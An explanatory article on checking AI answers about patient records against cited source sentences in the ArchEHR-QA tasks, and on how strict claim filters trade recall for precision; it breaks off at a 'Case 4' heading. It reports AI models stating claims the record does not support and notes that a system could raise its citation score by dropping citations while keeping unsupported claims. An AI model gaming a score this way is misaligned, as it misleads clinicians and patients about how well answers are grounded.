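# Checking AI answers about patient records against source sentences, and what strictness costs in recall

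## Questions about patient records and how the answers are scored

In grounded question answering over health records, a language model answers a question about one patient from that patient's record and cites the passages that support the answer. Models sometimes state things that the record does not support. A common remedy is a filter that keeps a statement only if a sentence in the record directly supports it. This filter also removes some true statements, because clinicians write notes for other clinicians and leave much unsaid. Estimates of both effects depend on what researchers count, and they count several different things under similar names.

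Much of the interest comes from patient portals, the websites where patients read their records and write to their clinicians. The volume of messages is rising, and Soni, Gayen and Demner-Fushman (2025), in *Overview of the ArchEHR-QA 2025 Shared Task on Grounded Question Answering*, count it among the main causes of clinicians' burden. A model could draft the reply for the clinician to check. They report that most earlier research on portal messages was about sorting them or helping patients phrase them, and that few of the systems that drafted replies used the record and nobody had evaluated how well the drafts used it. A general medical answer can explain what a procedure is for, but a patient who has just left hospital often wants to know why her doctors performed it, and answering that requires her record.

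### What an unsupported claim looks like

A claim is one statement in an answer that a reader can check on its own. A source sentence is a numbered sentence in the patient's record that the answer can cite. Grounding means tying each claim to the source sentences that support it. A claim that the record does not support is called an unsupported claim, or hallucination, even if it is true.

Soni and Demner-Fushman (2026), in *Automated evaluation can distinguish the good and bad AI responses*, collected answers from 28 AI systems to 100 questions. One question came from the child of an 88-year-old woman who had gone to hospital after hitting her head. The child asked whether the antibiotics she got there had been necessary. According to the discharge instructions, staff noticed that her oxygen level was low, took a chest x-ray, saw that she was developing pneumonia and started intravenous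 antibiotics, after which she improved. One AI answer said the antibiotics were a precaution against infection after the head injury and cited four source sentences, but the record contradicts this plausible explanation.

In *A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs related to Clinical Course* (Soni and Demner-Fushman, 2026), Llama 4, an open-weight model from Meta, made a smaller mistake on the same question. It correctly gave pneumonia as the reason, but wrote that the x-ray had "indicated low oxygen levels". An x-ray can't measure oxygen, and according to the record, the x-ray was taken because the patient's oxygen was low.

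An answer can also be correct when it goes beyond the record. *A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs related to Clinical Course* (Soni and Demner-Fushman, 2025), the preprint of the same paper, includes a clinician's answer about an emergency operation on a ruptured aortic aneurysm. The clinician explained that the patient would die without immediate repair. This is medically sound, but no sentence in the note contains it, so it is unsupported by the definition above. A checker that only looks for a supporting sentence will reject it along with the invented precaution.

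### The ArchEHR-QA dataset

All of these examples come from ArchEHR-QA (pronounced "Archer"), a dataset that Soni and Demner-Fushman built at the US National Library of Medicine. Some studies have used real portal messages, but their datasets are not public, so Soni and Demner-Fushman paired questions and notes from different people. The questions come from HealthCareMagic, a public forum where people ask doctors medical questions. The notes are discharge summaries from MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, two databases of deidentified records from a single hospital. The researchers kept forum posts with words such as "ICU" or "admitted", used a keyword search to find ten candidate notes for each post, and picked by hand the notes that could answer it. Where small details clashed, they edited the post rather than the note, for instance changing "mother" to "father". A question may therefore ask for something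 that the note doesn't contain. The organisers of the first competition on the dataset warn about this on its website, BioNLP's *ArchEHR-QA 2025*, and call it a natural situation.

Each case consists of the patient's question, a shorter version of it as a clinician would put it, an excerpt of the note with numbered sentences, and an answer by a clinician with citations. Every source sentence also has one of three labels:

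- *essential*: an answer must cite it;
- *supplementary*: an answer may cite it for support;
- *not-relevant*: an answer should not cite it.

In the 134 cases that Soni and Demner-Fushman describe, an excerpt averages 25.7 sentences, of which 6.6 are essential and 5.2 supplementary. The current release on PhysioNet, a repository for medical data, has 167 cases, according to its documentation page, *ArchEHR-QA* (Soni and Demner-Fushman, 2026).

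Answers are limited to 75 words, or about five sentences. The organisers chose this limit after their own trial runs and because earlier research had found that users prefer an answer of about a paragraph. A good answer has to compress, because it must cover more than six essential sentences in about five.

Under the annotator guidelines in Soni and Demner-Fushman's preprint, the clinician must cite every essential sentence and must not "introduce or infer information" that the discharge summary does not explicitly state. The aneurysm answer breaks the second rule in two of its five sentences, and the preprint has a note beside it that some sentences may be unsupported. A strict filter would therefore remove material even from the reference answers.

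The labels also depend on judgement. Clinicians who reviewed the initial labels kept 2,653 of 3,450, and a second reviewer then kept 2,874 of the clinicians' labels. The most common change in both rounds was from essential to supplementary (318 of 797 changes, then 323 of 576). The least settled part of the answer key is therefore which sentences an answer must cite and which it may cite, and the main score depends on this distinction.

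### Scoring an answer by hand

The 2025 competition ran at BioNLP, a workshop on biomedical language processing, with 20 cases for development and 100 for testing. In its single task, a system received the note excerpt and both versions of the question, and returned an answer of at most 75 words, with the numbers of the source sentences that supported each answer sentence. The organisers scored the citations as "factuality" and how closely the answer matched a reference text in wording and meaning as "relevance". They then averaged the two scores.

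Citation scores compare the sentences that the answer cites with the sentences in the clinicians' key:

- precision = correct citations ÷ all citations in the answer
- recall = correct citations ÷ all sentences in the key
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. A system with precision 0.9 and recall 0.1 gets an F1 of 0.18, while an ordinary average would give 0.5.

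Soni and colleagues' overview includes a case short enough to score by hand. A patient with severe abdominal pain had sludge in the common bile duct and took a medicine for it. The doctor advised ERCP (endoscopic retrograde cholangiopancreatography), a procedure that reaches the bile ducts through an endoscope. The patient asked whether the medication wouldn't flush the sludge out, and whether ERCP was the only cure. The clinician's version of the question is why ERCP "was recommended to him" over continuing with medication. (The note refers to the patient as "her", a mismatch left by pairing the question with the note.) The excerpt contains the following, in paraphrase.

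| No. | Content of the source sentence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | During ERCP, doctors placed a temporary pancreatic stent to get access, and a bile duct stent to drain an obstruction caused by stones and sludge | essential |
| 2 | Because her blood clotted too slowly (a raised INR), they did not cut the sphincter or remove stones | supplementary |
| 3 | Pus drained from the bile duct; the advice was at least a week of intravenous Zosyn, an antibiotic | not-relevant |
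| 4 | Doctors stopped vancomycin, another antibiotic | not-relevant |
| 5 | On hospital day 4 she went back to ERCP for a check of the stent, as her liver tests and bilirubin kept rising | essential |
| 6 | Sludge and stones had blocked the stent | essential |
| 7 | With her INR back to 1.2, doctors safely cut the sphincter and removed several stones and the stent | essential |
| 8 | A final x-ray of the bile ducts showed nothing left in them | supplementary |

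The overview also gives a three-sentence sample answer from a system. ERCP was recommended because medication alone may not clear the obstruction from stones and sludge [1]. The procedure allowed doctors to see the ducts, place a stent and later remove stones and sludge [1,7,8]. Medication such as Zosyn helped against infection but was not enough by itself to flush out the sludge and stones [3].

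This answer cites sentences 1, 3, 7 and 8. Under the "strict" score, only the essential sentences, 1, 5, 6 and 7, count as correct. Two of the four citations are correct, so precision is 0.5, and they cover two of the four essential sentences, so recall is also 0.5. Under the "lenient" score, the supplementary sentences 2 and 8 also count. Three of the four citations are now correct, so precision rises to 0.75. Recall stays at 0.5 because the answer cites three of the six accepted sentences.

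A different sample answer to the same case on the competition's website cites sentences 1, 5, 6 and 7, exactly as the clinician does.

| Answer to the ERCP case | Cites | Strict precision / recall / F1 | Lenient precision / recall / F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample answer in the overview | 1, 3, 7, 8 | 0.50 / 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.75 / 0.50 / 0.60 |
| Sample answer on the website | 1, 5, 6, 7 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.67 / 0.80 |
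| Clinician's answer | 1, 5, 6, 7 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.67 / 0.80 |

Lenient scoring counts a citation of a supplementary sentence as correct, but it also requires citing all the supplementary sentences for full recall, so the clinician's own answer falls short. "Strict" refers to which labels count as correct when it describes a score, and to how directly a source sentence has to state a claim when it describes verification, the kind of filter described at the start. Either kind of verification can be combined with either kind of score.

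The organisers calculate the "micro" F1 for a whole test set by adding up the correct, wrong and missing citations of all cases before dividing, so cases with many essential sentences weigh more. The "macro" F1 is the average of the scores of single cases. The score also depends on the key. When the organisers replaced a preliminary version of the key with the reconciled one, the strict micro F1 of their own baseline system rose from 33.6% to 43.7% on the same answers. The development cases are an imperfect guide to the test because they have 1.3 supplementary sentences each on average, while the test cases have 5.5.

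### Matching the key, having support, being complete

A citation score measures whether an answer cites the same sentences as the clinicians' key. It does not measure whether the record supports the answer's claims or whether the answer is complete. The name "factuality" makes it easy to confuse the three.

The claims in the overview's sample answer vary in how well the excerpt supports them. The excerpt directly supports the claims that stones and sludge caused an obstruction, that doctors placed a stent, and that they later removed stones. Other claims need a small inference. Sentence 3 mentions pus and an antibiotic but not the word "infection", which any clinician would infer. But nothing in the excerpt supports the claim that answers the patient's question, which is that medication was not enough to flush out the sludge. Zosyn is an antibiotic, which nobody would give for that purpose,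 and the excerpt doesn't mention any drug failing to clear the duct.

The citation score registers none of this. Sentence 3 lowers precision because the clinicians labelled it not-relevant, and it would do so behind a perfectly true claim. If the system deleted that one citation and kept the unsupported claim, strict precision would go up from 0.5 to 0.67. The rules allow for it: according to BioNLP's task website, the evaluation may ignore answer sentences without citations. The website's own sample answer goes further. It contains the remark that medications alone could not have removed the stones, for which the excerpt again has no support, and its strict F1 is a perfect 1.0. (At well over 75 words it would have broken the length limit.)

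The organisers wrote those two examples as illustrations, but the same thing happened in testing. Llama 4's answer about the antibiotics, which describes an x-ray as measuring oxygen, cites sentences 5 and 6, the essential ones. Soni and Demner-Fushman list this answer as the model's best case for factuality.

Soni and Demner-Fushman had three medical students rate each of the 2,800 answers, then compared the ranking of the 28 systems by these ratings with their ranking by automatic scores. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Tau between citation F1 and the students' ratings of how the answers used the evidence was 0.33 to 0.39, depending on how they combined the ratings. For citation precision it was only 0.11 to 0.16. A measure of word overlap with the essential sentences did better, at 0.55 to 0.66. They suggest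 the likely reason is that nearly all the systems choose their citations in a separate step before writing the final answer, so citation F1 mostly reflects that step. They caution against treating a high citation F1 as proof that an answer uses its evidence well.

I would not lean on the students' ratings as a count of hallucinations either.

The students had a separate label for answers with an assertion that the record refutes. But an answer with one supported assertion could pass on evidence even if its other assertions merely lacked support. All three raters agreed on only 66% of answers.

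An answer can be supported by the record and still be incomplete. In another question from the dataset, the child of a woman with liver cirrhosis asked about treatment for fluid that had built up in her chest. Llama 4 named her two diuretics, gave the doses and described the monitoring. Soni and Demner-Fushman found support in the note for all the clinical information it gave. But the answer left out that doctors had drained the fluid with a needle, and that she was to see the liver specialists again. These are omissions, meaning facts in the record that the question calls for but the answer lacks. A filter that removes unsupported claims would leave this answer unchanged.

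Of these scores, citation recall comes closest to measuring omissions, and it works tolerably in the ERCP case. The sample answer doesn't cite sentences 5 and 6, and it omits the facts in them, that the liver values kept rising and that the stent had blocked. But recall can err in both directions. Soni and Demner-Fushman saw answers that cited the right sentence but didn't convey what it said. And under the guidelines, if several sentences contain the same critical information, all of them are essential, so an answer that states the fact once and cites one of those sentences loses recall even though it is complete for the reader.

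### The four subtasks of 2026

The second competition took place at CL4Health, a workshop on language processing for patients. The organisers' call for participation, CL4Health's *ArchEHR-QA 2026*, divided the work into four parts, and teams could enter any of them. The scores in the table come from *Yale-DM-Lab at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, a paper by one participating team, Irankhah and Fodeh (2026).

| Subtask | What the system returns | Score |
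|---|---|---|
| 1. Question interpretation | The patient's question as a clinician would put it, in at most 15 words | Similarity to the clinician's version |
| 2. Evidence identification | The minimal set of source sentences needed to answer the question | Strict micro F1 |
| 3. Answer generation | An answer of at most 75 words | Text measures such as word overlap and similarity of meaning |
| 4. Evidence alignment | For each sentence of a finished answer, the source sentences that support it | Micro F1 |

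Evidence identification is close to the citation half of the 2025 task, without the answer. The instruction to find a "minimal" set can conflict with the guideline on repeated information, because a system that drops a duplicate sentence to keep its set small can lose recall.

Evidence alignment is the subtask closest to what a claim filter does. The system receives an answer written by a clinician, rather than writing its own, and finds the links between that answer and the patient record. The organisers planned to release the test material on the day submissions for subtasks 2 and 3 closed, presumably because it gives away the reference answers. According to *UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (Arvan, Haeri, Parde and colleagues, 2026), the test set has 147 cases, compared with 47 for subtasks 2 and 3.

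Alignment is scored on text from clinicians, so the score does not measure how often a model makes things up. High precision means that the system proposed few links that the clinicians had not made. It is not evidence that the system makes fewer unsupported claims when it writes its own answers. Answer generation does test a model's own text, but its scores measure resemblance to a reference, not the number of unsupported claims.

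Alignment can measure well how much recall a system loses by accepting only direct statements. The clinician's answer to the ERCP case has five sentences and five links: the first two sentences link to source sentence 1, and the others to 5, 6 and 7. The first sentence says ERCP was recommended to place a stent, but source sentence 1 mentions the stent without a recommendation. The third gives "no improvement in liver function" as the reason for the repeat procedure, but source sentence 5 reports only rising liver tests and bilirubin, so a reader needs some medical knowledge to connect the two. Both links rely on implicit support, meaning support that takes an inference, medical knowledge or several sentences read together. A system that rejected both and found the other three would have a precision of 1.0, a recall of 0.6 and an F1 of 0.75.

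## How a strict claim filter works, step by step

A claim filter sits between the model that writes an answer and the person who reads it. Most designs go through the same five steps:

1. Split the answer into claims.
2. Find source sentences that might support each claim.
3. Judge whether they do.
4. Turn that judgement into a decision, with a threshold or a vote.
5. Delete, rewrite or flag the claims that fail.

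The filter can lose a true fact at any step, and at the first two steps this can happen before a verifier checks the fact. Some systems check links between sentences instead of checking claims, and others choose the source sentences before writing the answer, but both kinds lose facts in much the same ways.

### Splitting the answer into claims

Filters split answers into claims because a sentence can be partly right. Llama 4's sentence about the x-ray gave the correct diagnosis but misstated what the x-ray measured. A single verdict on the whole sentence would either keep the mistake or discard the correct diagnosis.

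The usual unit is the atomic claim. The annotation guidelines of *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026) define it as a single, indivisible assertion with a subject, a predicate and an object. Annotators should also preserve each claim's full context and add a date. These demands conflict, because the smaller the claim, the more context someone has to put back. There is also no natural point at which to stop splitting claims. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, point out that a claim about a plastic bag ban in California can be reduced to "California exists".

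Splitting an answer into claims can easily drop its conditions. *MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) examined answers to patients' questions from online forums. One answer said that if the tests are rare or uncommon, the doctors may recommend a specialist who knows them better. FActScore, a widely used splitting method developed on biographies, turned this sentence into three claims: the tests are rare, the tests are uncommon, and "they" may recommend a specialist. The answer never asserted the first two, and the third omits the condition. A strict filter would correctly find no support in the record for the claim that the tests are rare, but the error came from the splitting, not the answer.

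Two annotators labelled the claims from three such answers. Only 14 of FActScore's 75 claims were valid, compared with 28 of 39 from the method that Huang and colleagues designed for medical text. Three answers are far too few for a reliable error rate, but they do show how a clean-up step can fail. A filter called Core, meant to remove duplicate and unfaithful claims, cut the 39 claims to 26. The number of valid claims also fell, from 28 to 19, so their share barely changed, from 72% to 73%.

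Splitters also skip some information. Metropolitansky and Larson broke the sentences of 396 general-interest answers from Microsoft Copilot into pieces of information and measured how many of the verifiable pieces appeared in the extracted claims. Their own method, Claimify, covered 87.6%, and an earlier one, VeriScore, covered 56.1%. Claimify drops a whole sentence if it can't determine the meaning, even when parts of the sentence are clear. This happened to between 2.4% and 5.4% of sentences, depending on the model. Skipped pieces are never checked, and they are lost if the filter writes a new answer from the surviving claims but remain if it edits the original answer.

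Splitting "A because B" into A and B removes the "because". Both halves can then pass even if the connection is false, or a conclusion can fail because its premises are in another claim. Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tested larger units in *MedSNIP*. They started with 5,755 claims from 276 medical answers, and physicians had already labelled each claim true or false. They grouped these into 2,524 "snippets" that keep, for example, a lab value with its reference range. With GPT-5.4 as the verifier, the F1 for spotting false statements rose from 0.36 to 0.43 overall, and from 0.30 to 0.39 on causal and conditional chains. Clearer wording explained only about a quarter of the gain on grouped claims, and the grouping explained the rest.

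People made those snippets. When a model did the grouping instead, only the strongest of six verifiers did significantly better than with atomic claims, and four did worse. Larger units also mean that a filter that deletes rejected units removes more true content with each rejection.

Patient records are harder to split into facts than the answers in these studies, which are about other subjects. In *FactEHR* (2024), Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues had four language models split 2,168 real clinical notes into facts. When GPT-4o split discharge summaries, 97% of its facts followed from the note, but they covered only 79% of the note's sentences. Expert reviewers judged only one of 20 lists of facts complete. If a filter compares answers with such a list, a true claim has nothing to match when its fact is missing. The models tested are from 2024, and prose answers seem easier to split.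 In *VetScore* (2026), a check of 120 segments of veterinary answers found problems in 11, mostly minor, and no omissions.

### Finding candidates and judging support

An ArchEHR-QA excerpt is short enough for a model to read in full for every claim. A full record can run to many documents, so it needs a search step first. If the search misses the one sentence that supports a claim, the claim fails no matter how good the verifier is.

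The way a system combines search and support can also penalise true claims. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, score a claim *c* against the retrieved passages *d* like this:

score(*c*) = the highest value, over all *d*, of similarity(query, *d*) × similarity(*c*, *d*)

Suppose a passage scores 0.9 for matching the claim but only 0.4 for resembling the search query. The claim then scores 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. The formula uses only the best single passage, so it doesn't combine the scores of two passages that support a claim only when read together.

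Verifiers are either prompted language models or smaller entailment models, which are trained to decide whether one text follows from another. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared several on general knowledge and mathematics in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* One variant checks each claim against the reference text sentence by sentence, and accepts it only if at least one sentence supports it and none contradicts it. This rule can reject correct claims about a hospital stay, because the facts change from day to day. In the ERCP case, doctors removed no stones in the first procedure (sentence 2) but removed several in the second (sentence 7). The correct claim that doctors removed the stones could fail because of sentence 2. Dating every claim would help if the verifier uses the dates.

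A variant that reads the whole reference at once avoids this problem. In a test on biographies, it matched or beat the language models' own confidence scores while using less than a hundredth of the computing. Measuring how accurate verifiers are on clinical text is a separate task that requires expert judgements.

At this step, the model also applies the instruction to accept only direct statements. *HealthNLP_Retrievers at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026) reports that strict prompts made the model skip some sentences that gave implicit support or were part of a longer chain of evidence.

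### Thresholds and votes

Turning a verifier's scores into decisions requires a cut-off. Conformal filtering, which Chen and colleagues studied, calculates the cut-off from labelled examples. For each question in a calibration set, it finds the highest score that any unsupported claim received. It then sets the cut-off so that no unsupported claim gets through in a chosen share of questions, say 95%. The guarantee holds only if new questions resemble the calibration set.

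Rehman and Yeh calibrated on 30 questions at a time. With a 95% target, the threshold is the value at rank 31 × 0.95, rounded up, which is 30 out of 30. This is the score of the highest-scoring unsupported claim in the set, so that one claim determines how much true material the filter discards from all other answers.

Across two models and three sets of general-knowledge questions, only 11% to 43% of claims survived the filter, and 17% to 60% of answers had anything left. The filter emptied the most answers, 83%, for GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, on questions that people had typed into a search engine. Before filtering, 65% of the model's answers were fully supported. Afterwards, 89% of the non-empty ones were. By convention, an empty answer counts as fully supported, so the overall figure is about 98% (0.83 + 0.17 × 0.89). In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented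 Generation* (2026), Chen and colleagues warn that a threshold can look reliable "simply by removing nearly all content". They therefore also report "power", the average share of true claims that survive, which is the filter's recall. At high targets, power was low for every scoring method they tried.

These figures shouldn't be applied directly to patient records. Rehman and Yeh's score measures similarity, which is a weak stand-in for support, and a better verifier should lose less. But the same trade-off appears in medicine. Iqbal and colleagues tested a verifier that searches for evidence and gives a confidence score with each verdict. When they accepted only verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.90, F1 on the test set rose from 0.50 to 0.55, but the share of statements that received a verdict fell from 97% to 61%.

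Voting means running the verifier several times and taking the majority verdict. This reduces random errors but makes consistent ones more frequent. With five independent runs, a true claim that the verifier accepts 90% of the time passes the vote 99% of the time. A true claim that it accepts only 30% of the time, perhaps because the support is implicit, passes 16% of the time.

### Deleting, rewriting or flagging

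In the pipeline that Chen and colleagues describe, a language model merges the claims that pass the filter into a new paragraph. Because the filter only removes claims, it can't supply facts that the original answer left out. In the case of the woman who had hit her head, deleting the invented precaution removes the error, but the answer still doesn't tell her child about the pneumonia.

Rewriting can repair an answer, but the new text may contain new errors. *VERGE* (2026) describes a system that extracts symptoms of early-onset colorectal cancer from clinical notes. When a claim fails verification, the system sends it to a "Refiner", along with the full note and tags for what was wrong. The system also checks findings it has recorded as absent by searching the note for text that affirms them, so it can recover facts that an earlier step missed.

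Flagging marks a doubtful claim but leaves it in the answer. The clinician then has to look up every flagged claim, which uses up time that drafting answers was meant to save.

### Neural's alignment pipeline

A team called Neural built one of the strictest systems in the 2026 competition for evidence alignment. *Neural at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (Majeedi, Gajjala and colleagues, 2026) describes three stages, all using OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

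In stage A, the model proposes links between answer sentences and source sentences and gives each link a confidence. The prompt allows a link only if the answer sentence paraphrases, summarises or refers to something the source sentence explicitly states. It excludes links based on background context or inference. Every answer sentence must still get at least one link, so if no source sentence directly supports it, the model picks the closest one and assigns a confidence of 0.10 to 0.30.

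In stage B, the model reviews its own work as a "strict reviewer". Its main job is to remove links, and it may add one only if the support is direct and explicit.

Stage C asks three questions about each remaining link:

1. Does the answer sentence directly paraphrase or refer to specific information in the source sentence?
2. If the source sentence were gone, would the answer sentence lose a specific piece of evidence?
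3. Is the connection direct, without inference or intermediate reasoning?

The system discards any link that fails one of these checks. It then repeats the entire procedure, typically three to five times with some randomness, and keeps a link only if at least half the runs produced it and its average confidence is 0.9 or more. Suppose three of five runs propose a link, with confidences of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80. Enough runs produced the link, but the system rejects it because its average confidence is only 0.88.

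The filter is unlikely to keep sentences that support a claim only implicitly. The ban on inference applies in all three stages, and the fallback links from stage A, which might have caught such sentences, start far below the final threshold. The second question can also exclude repeated evidence. If a note gives the diagnosis twice, removing either sentence takes nothing away from the answer, so both links fail if the question is applied literally, even though the clinicians' guidelines call for citing both sentences.

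On the test set, the pipeline reached a precision of 84.3% and a recall of 73.7%, so it missed more than a quarter of the clinicians' links. Majeedi and colleagues write that their conservative choices favour precision and may not suit every clinical use. They report one score for the whole pipeline, so readers can't tell how much of the lost recall comes from the three questions. They tuned the threshold on only 20 cases. The prompts above are starting versions, which an automatic optimiser then reworded.

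### KR Labs' verbatim templates

Kovács, Schmitt and Recski (2025), in *KR Labs at ArchEHR-QA 2025*, tried to make a filter unnecessary by composing the answer from sentences copied from the record, which would leave nothing to verify.

The system first asks Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google, which source sentences are relevant. The model then drafts a template for the question, and the system fills its slots with the chosen sentences word for word. The model can't invent a diagnosis or a dose in a slot, because it doesn't write what goes there.

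The model can still choose the wrong sentences. In one published example, about the ruptured aortic aneurysm, the template opens with "The emergency salvage repair was performed due to:" and three copied sentences follow. The first says the patient came to the hospital for emergency repair of the rupture, the second describes the operation, and the third says his wound is healing well except for a small open area. Every copied word is in the record, but the answer gives a healing wound as a reason for the operation that caused it. Kovács and colleagues acknowledge that the template text, which the model writes itself, can introduce such errors.

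Three copied sentences were too long for the 75-word limit, so a second prompt summarised them, and the text was no longer verbatim. The summary reduced the sentence about the wound to "See also" followed by the sentence's number.

Soni and colleagues scored the system against the reconciled answer key. Its strict precision was 34.3% and its recall 66.4%, so about two thirds of its citations were to sentences that weren't essential, and it missed about a third of the essential sentences. Some of the extra citations were harmless, because the clinicians had labelled those sentences supplementary. But even under the lenient score, precision was only 57.6%, so about 42% of citations pointed to sentences labelled not-relevant.

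Choosing more sentences would not have solved this. On the development cases, the Gemma extractor found 73% of the relevant sentences with a precision of 0.56. A small classifier that the team trained on synthetic notes found 91%, but with a precision of 0.46. The two versions had almost the same overall score in the competition. The clinician's explanation of why the aneurysm operation was urgent is not in the note, so no choice of sentences could supply it.

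### The ERCP case under a strict rule

The clinician's answer to the ERCP case splits into about ten claims. The table shows a manual check of each claim against the source sentence the clinician cited for it, using Neural's ban on inference. Another reader might split the answer or judge borderline claims differently.

| Claim in the clinician's answer | Source sentence | Does the sentence state it directly? | Result |
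|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors recommended ERCP | 1 | No, it describes the procedure without a recommendation | Delete |
| The reason for ERCP was to place a bile duct stent | 1 | No, it gives the purpose of the stent, not of the procedure | Delete |
| The stent was there to drain an obstruction | 1 | Yes | Keep |
| Stones and sludge caused the obstruction | 1 | Yes | Keep |
| Liver function did not improve | 5 | No, it reports rising test values | Delete |
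| The patient had a second ERCP | 5 | Yes | Keep |
| The lack of improvement was the reason for it | 5 | No, the stated reason is the rising values | Delete |
| Stones and sludge had blocked the first stent | 6 | Yes | Keep |
| Doctors removed the stones and the stent | 7 | Yes | Keep |
| They did so by cutting the sphincter | 7 | Yes | Keep |

To get from "LFTs and bilirubin continued an upward trend" in the note to the clinician's "no improvement in liver function", a reader has to know that LFTs are liver function tests and that a rise in bilirubin or liver enzymes is a bad sign. (For albumin, often reported in the same panel, a fall is the bad sign.) The reader then has to infer that the liver has not improved if the values are still getting worse. The rule forbids this inference, although no clinician would hesitate to make it.

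The filter keeps six claims about what the doctors did and deletes four about why they did it. The patient had asked why he needed ERCP at all, so the remaining claims don't answer his question.

The citation score doesn't reflect the damage, because the six surviving claims still cite sentences 1, 5, 6 and 7, so strict precision and recall are both 1.0. A filter that judged whole sentences would delete the clinician's first and third sentences. The answer would then lose the second ERCP and the reason for it, and the strict recall of the remaining citations would fall to 0.75.

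The third sentence would pass all three of Neural's questions if it were rewritten as "She had a second ERCP because her liver tests and bilirubin kept rising," though the patient may not know what this means for her liver.

On the sample answer from Soni and colleagues' overview, the same rule works as its designers intended. It deletes the unsupported claim that medication was not enough and the claim about the infection, which the excerpt supports only implicitly.

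### Adding up the losses

The numbers here and in the next part are made up for illustration. Suppose a model's answers contain 100 claims, 90 supported and 10 unsupported. A filter keeps 80% of the supported claims and 20% of the unsupported ones.

- supported claims kept: 0.8 × 90 = 72
- unsupported claims kept: 0.2 × 10 = 2
- claims remaining: 74, of which 2 ÷ 74 = 2.7% are unsupported

The filter deletes 26 claims, 18 of which were true. This lowers the unsupported share from 10% to 2.7% but removes a fifth of the true claims. How worthwhile this tradeoff is depends on how often the model produces unsupported claims before filtering.

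| Unsupported claims per 100 | Unsupported share after filtering | Inventions removed | True claims lost | True claims lost per invention removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.7% | 24 | 14 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 2.7% | 8 | 18 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 0.5% | 1.6 | 19.6 | 12.3 |

The filter is the same in every row. As models' answers contain fewer invented claims, the filter deletes more true claims for each invented one it catches.

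Losses also compound across steps. Suppose 95% of true claims remain intact after splitting, the search finds the supporting sentence for 90% of those, the verifier accepts 90% of the claims with a supporting sentence, and 95% of accepted claims pass the vote. The share of true claims that reaches the reader is then 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.73, so more than a quarter are lost even though no single step loses more than a tenth.

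Multiplying the rates gives an exact result only if each rate is measured on the claims that the previous step passed on. If researchers measure each rate separately on a full set of claims, multiplying them can overstate the total loss, because the same difficult claims tend to fail at several steps, but the filter can lose each claim only once.

### When to keep a doubtful claim

How strict a filter should be depends on how harmful each of its two kinds of error is. Let *p* be the probability that the record supports a claim, *c_f* the harm of showing the reader an invented claim, and *c_o* the harm of omitting a true one.

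- If the filter keeps the claim, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *c_f*.
- If it deletes the claim, the expected cost is *p* × *c_o*.

Keeping is at least as good when (1 − *p*) × *c_f* ≤ *p* × *c_o*. Moving the terms with *p* to one side gives *c_f* ≤ *p* × (*c_f* + *c_o*), and therefore:

keep the claim if *p* ≥ *c_f* ÷ (*c_f* + *c_o*)

If an invented claim is four times as bad as an omission, the threshold is 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. If they are equally bad, it is 0.5. By the same formula, a threshold of 0.9, like Neural's, implies that a wrong link is nine times as bad as a missing one. Conformal filtering limits how often an answer may contain an unsupported claim, but it has no term for omissions, so it may remove any number of supported claims to meet that limit.

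The filter can also flag a claim for a clinician to check. Let *c_r* be the cost of that check, and assume that the clinician is always right. With *c_f* = 4, *c_o* = 1 and *c_r* = 0.4, expected cost is lowest when the filter keeps claims with *p* above 0.9, deletes those below 0.4 and flags the rest. With the same *c_f* and *c_o*, flagging never lowers the expected cost if *c_r* is above 0.8.

The rule assumes that *p* is a real probability, so that about 80% of claims with a score of 0.8 have support. The confidences in Neural and MedSNIP are numbers that a language model writes when asked, and they may not meet this condition. Strict verification adds another mismatch because it scores whether a sentence states the claim directly, while the rule needs the probability that the record supports the claim, directly or by inference. For "liver function did not improve", the first score is low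 and the second is close to 1. Under any sensible weighting of the two possible errors, keeping an unsupported claim and deleting a supported one, the rule would keep this claim, which the strict filter deletes.

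## Error analyses: which true facts a strict filter drops

Recall measures how many links a strict system missed, but not which facts were in them, so researchers read individual cases to find out. The most detailed published example comes from a team that made its system strict on purpose and then described a case in which this went wrong.

### The HealthNLP_Retrievers system

*HealthNLP_Retrievers at ArchEHR-QA 2026* describes a system that uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in four stages, one for each subtask. The system shortens the patient's question, scores the source sentences for relevance, writes an answer, and links the answer to the source sentences.

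The scoring stage favours recall because the team considers missed evidence a serious problem in healthcare. The model gives each sentence 1 to 5 points. A direct answer, a confirmed diagnosis or the outcome of a medication gets 5, and a sentence that qualifies such a finding gets 4. Background, admission dates and clinical history get 3. The system keeps sentences with at least 4 points. If there are none, it keeps those with at least 3, and if the request fails, it takes the first three sentences of the note.

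A single sentence with 4 points switches off this fallback and excludes all the background. Although the stage favours recall, it found only 62.1% of the essential sentences on the test set. The answer-writing stage gets the full note as well as the selected sentences, so it may make up for some of these omissions.

In the linking stage, by contrast, the team told the model to link conservatively, citing only sentences that directly support the answer and leaving out unnecessary background. The system finished ninth in evidence alignment, with 83.8% precision, 71.1% recall and an F1 of 76.9%. For every 100 links in the clinicians' key, it found about 71, missed about 29 and added about 14 that the clinicians had not made. Yurt, Karl and colleagues (2026), in *sebis at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, point out that under the official scoring script, even a system that links everything to everything doesn't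 reach 100% recall.

Some facts are lost earlier, when the system rewrites the patient's question. One patient with chest pain listed several substances he had taken, including cocaine, which can cause chest pain. The clinician's version of the question kept them, but the system's version asked only about "potential causes of the patient's persistent chest pain".

### Case 4

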